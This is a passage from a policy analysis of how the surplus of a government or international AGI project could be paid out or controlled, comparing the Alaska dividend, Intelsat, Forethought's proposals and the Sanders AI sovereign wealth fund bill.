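The size of the payment is much less secure. It was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. State law sets a formula for it, but in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money because low oil prices had left the state with a large deficit. Three current and former legislators sued, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the payment needs an appropriation every year and that the governor can veto it, whatever the formula requires. The legislature now weighs the payment against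 spending on schools and roads in each annual budget.

If an AGI project paid its surplus directly to citizens, its managers could not hoard it. Voters would notice a missing payment far sooner than a missing line in the budget, so a president would find it hard to divert the money. But the payments would also give voters a reason to want more sales. If the United States shared $20 billion equally, each person would get about $59, which is probably too little to change anyone's vote. A $750 billion surplus would give each person about $2,200. If a safety delay cut that surplus by a fifth, each person would lose about $440, and politicians who supported the delay would have to justify the loss to voters.

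### Intelsat's shared ownership

Intelsat was an international organisation that built and ran a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how member countries invested in it, paid to use the satellites and received returns on their investment. A member with 10% of the shares and 10% of the traffic had little reason to want higher prices, because it would get back as an owner roughly what it paid as a customer. A member whose share of the traffic was larger than its share of the ownership would lose from higher prices.

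Congress had little say over the American money in Intelsat. In 1962 it created COMSAT, a private company that represented the United States in Intelsat and managed the network. COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares, so its shareholders provided the American investment and received the returns. The president appointed only three of COMSAT's 15 directors.

Intelsat's founding agreements of 1964 gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, though important decisions also needed some votes from allies. Those agreements were temporary, and members had to negotiate replacements, which from 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and began moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. The US negotiators had expected to lose influence later and accepted this in return for a quick start. Competition from other satellites and undersea cables later weakened Intelsat, and its members privatised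 it in 2001.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a similar body for AGI. The United States would provide 52% of the capital and receive the same share of the profit. Other founding members would have 15%, and 10% would go to countries that followed the rules on training powerful models. Companies and other countries could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could decide most matters alone, but releasing a model would require a two-thirds vote.

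*Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, a post on LessWrong, rates the concentration of power in an Intelsat-style project as medium, compared with high for one like the Manhattan Project. This seems right for power between countries, but within the United States, the executive would probably cast the American votes. Congress would have the most influence when it voted on the country's investment, and again if the project needed more capital. America's share of the profit would normally go to the Treasury, but the member countries might agree to reinvest the profit instead of paying it out.

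Forethought's draft treaty also has an end date. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Five years after AGI could be too late, because the project might already have made most of the important decisions.

### The Sanders bill and the commission's own budget

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on June 18, 2026. It would give the government half of every company with more than $200 million in yearly AI sales, though it would not create a state AGI project. The companies would have to issue new shares to the government. In an example from the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a company with 100 shares would issue another 100, which would reduce an investor's 10% stake to 5%. The government would also receive shares whenever a company issued more,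 to keep its stake at half.

The shares would go into a fund that Sen. Bernie Sanders's office values at about $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The office expects 5% of the fund each year, or $350 billion, to provide more than $1,000 for everyone in America. Sanders promises in his summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* that the fund "will distribute" this money, but the bill only authorises Congress to appropriate it, so nobody would receive a payment until Congress passed another law.

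The fund might not have $350 billion in cash either. The bill doesn't require it to sell shares to make the payments, so much of the money would have to come from company dividends. If those came to 1% of the companies' value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 per person.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund, vote its shares and put representatives on company boards. The president would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's consent, but would have to choose four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House. They would serve five-year terms, and no more than four could belong to one party. With half the votes in each company, the commission could block proposals but would need support from other shareholders to pass its own.

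The commission's costs "shall be paid from the assets and income" of the fund. GAO would probably treat this clause as a permanent appropriation, though the bill doesn't mention an appropriation for these costs. Congress would have to vote before the public got its 5%, but apparently not before the commission paid its staff and consultants. The bill caps salaries but not the number of staff or the commission's total costs. If the commission spent 0.1% of the fund each year, its annual budget would be $7 billion, and the public's 5% would shrink by that amount.

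Independent funding would protect the commission from AI companies that lobbied Congress to cut its budget, but it would do less to protect it from the president. The bill allows the president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court struck down the same protection for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020. In 2025 it let President Trump keep dismissed members of two federal boards out of office while they challenged their removal. A president who could dismiss commissioners freely would have great influence over half the votes in every large AI company. Replacements would have to come from the congressional lists, but the president could leave seats empty. The bill sets no quorum, so it is unclear whether the remaining commissioners could keep voting the shares.

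The American Action Forum objects that government representatives on a company's board could put the government's goals ahead of the company's interests, and that shareholders couldn't sue them for it. Sanders intends this, because he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. The Forum also points out that the same commission would put people with the same goals on the boards of rival companies. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate how rivals compete, but this ban would be hard to enforce. Companies could also use their ties to the government to keep new competitors out.

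Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the government would have an incentive to make sure the companies never fail. The bill forbids using the fund to rescue them, but Congress could still use other money. A Congress that relied on $350 billion a year from the fund would find it hard to refuse a rescue.

The bill may never take effect. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and the Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge it in court.

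### A $20 billion surplus under each rule

The table applies each rule to the same $20 billion. The row for the Sanders bill treats the project as a company that pays its whole surplus to shareholders.

| Rule | Where the $20 billion goes | Who may spend it | How Congress can stop the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the Treasury | $20 billion to the general fund | Whoever Congress chooses | Do nothing |
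| Project keeps 30% | $6 billion to the project, $14 billion to the Treasury | Managers spend the $6 billion | Pass a law to stop the $6 billion |
| Reserved account, with $8 billion released | $8 billion to the project, $12 billion stays in the account | Managers, for purposes Congress approved | Do nothing next year |
| Norwegian-style fund | $20 billion invested, about $0.6 billion a year for the budget | Whoever Congress chooses | Do nothing |
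| Authority that expires | $20 billion to the project | Managers, until the deadline | Pass a law before the deadline, or do nothing after it |
| Payments to citizens | About $59 per person | Households | Do nothing if payments need a yearly vote, as in Alaska |
| Intelsat-style project | $10.4 billion to the US, $3 billion to other founders, $2 billion to countries that follow the rules, $4.6 billion to other investors | Each recipient | Do nothing, for the US share only |
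| Sanders bill | $10 billion to the fund, $10 billion to private shareholders | The commission for its own costs, then Congress for up to 5% of the fund's value | Pass a law to stop the commission's spending; do nothing to stop the rest |

### Protection from Congress or from the president

A rule that protects the project from a hostile Congress often leaves it more exposed to the president. If a permanent formula lets the project keep $6 billion a year, and rival AI companies turn Congress against it, the president can veto a bill that would take the money away. But a president who replaced the managers and used the money for surveillance could also veto that bill.

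Yearly votes have the opposite effect. The president couldn't lawfully spend the surplus without the consent of both chambers, but either chamber could close the project, perhaps because the project had refused to release a dangerous model that a powerful company wanted to use.

Congress could reduce both risks by applying different rules to different parts of the money. For example, it could let the project keep $2 billion as a reserve to run existing models and pay its safety staff, and require a yearly vote to spend the other $18 billion. A hostile House could then stop the project from growing but couldn't close it immediately. A president who took over the board would control $2 billion rather than $20 billion, and even less if the right to spend the reserve lapsed when a president dismissed a director. A spending cap, like a debt ceiling, could keep the reserve from growing without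 a vote.

None of this would help if the president and majorities in both chambers wanted to change the rules together. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's fund from politicians, but amending the US Constitution to protect the surplus in the same way would be much harder. Allies might be a more realistic check. Forethought's proposal would put half of the project's computing power outside the United States and give every founding member a way to shut the data centres down, so a government that tried to take all the profit could lose the project.
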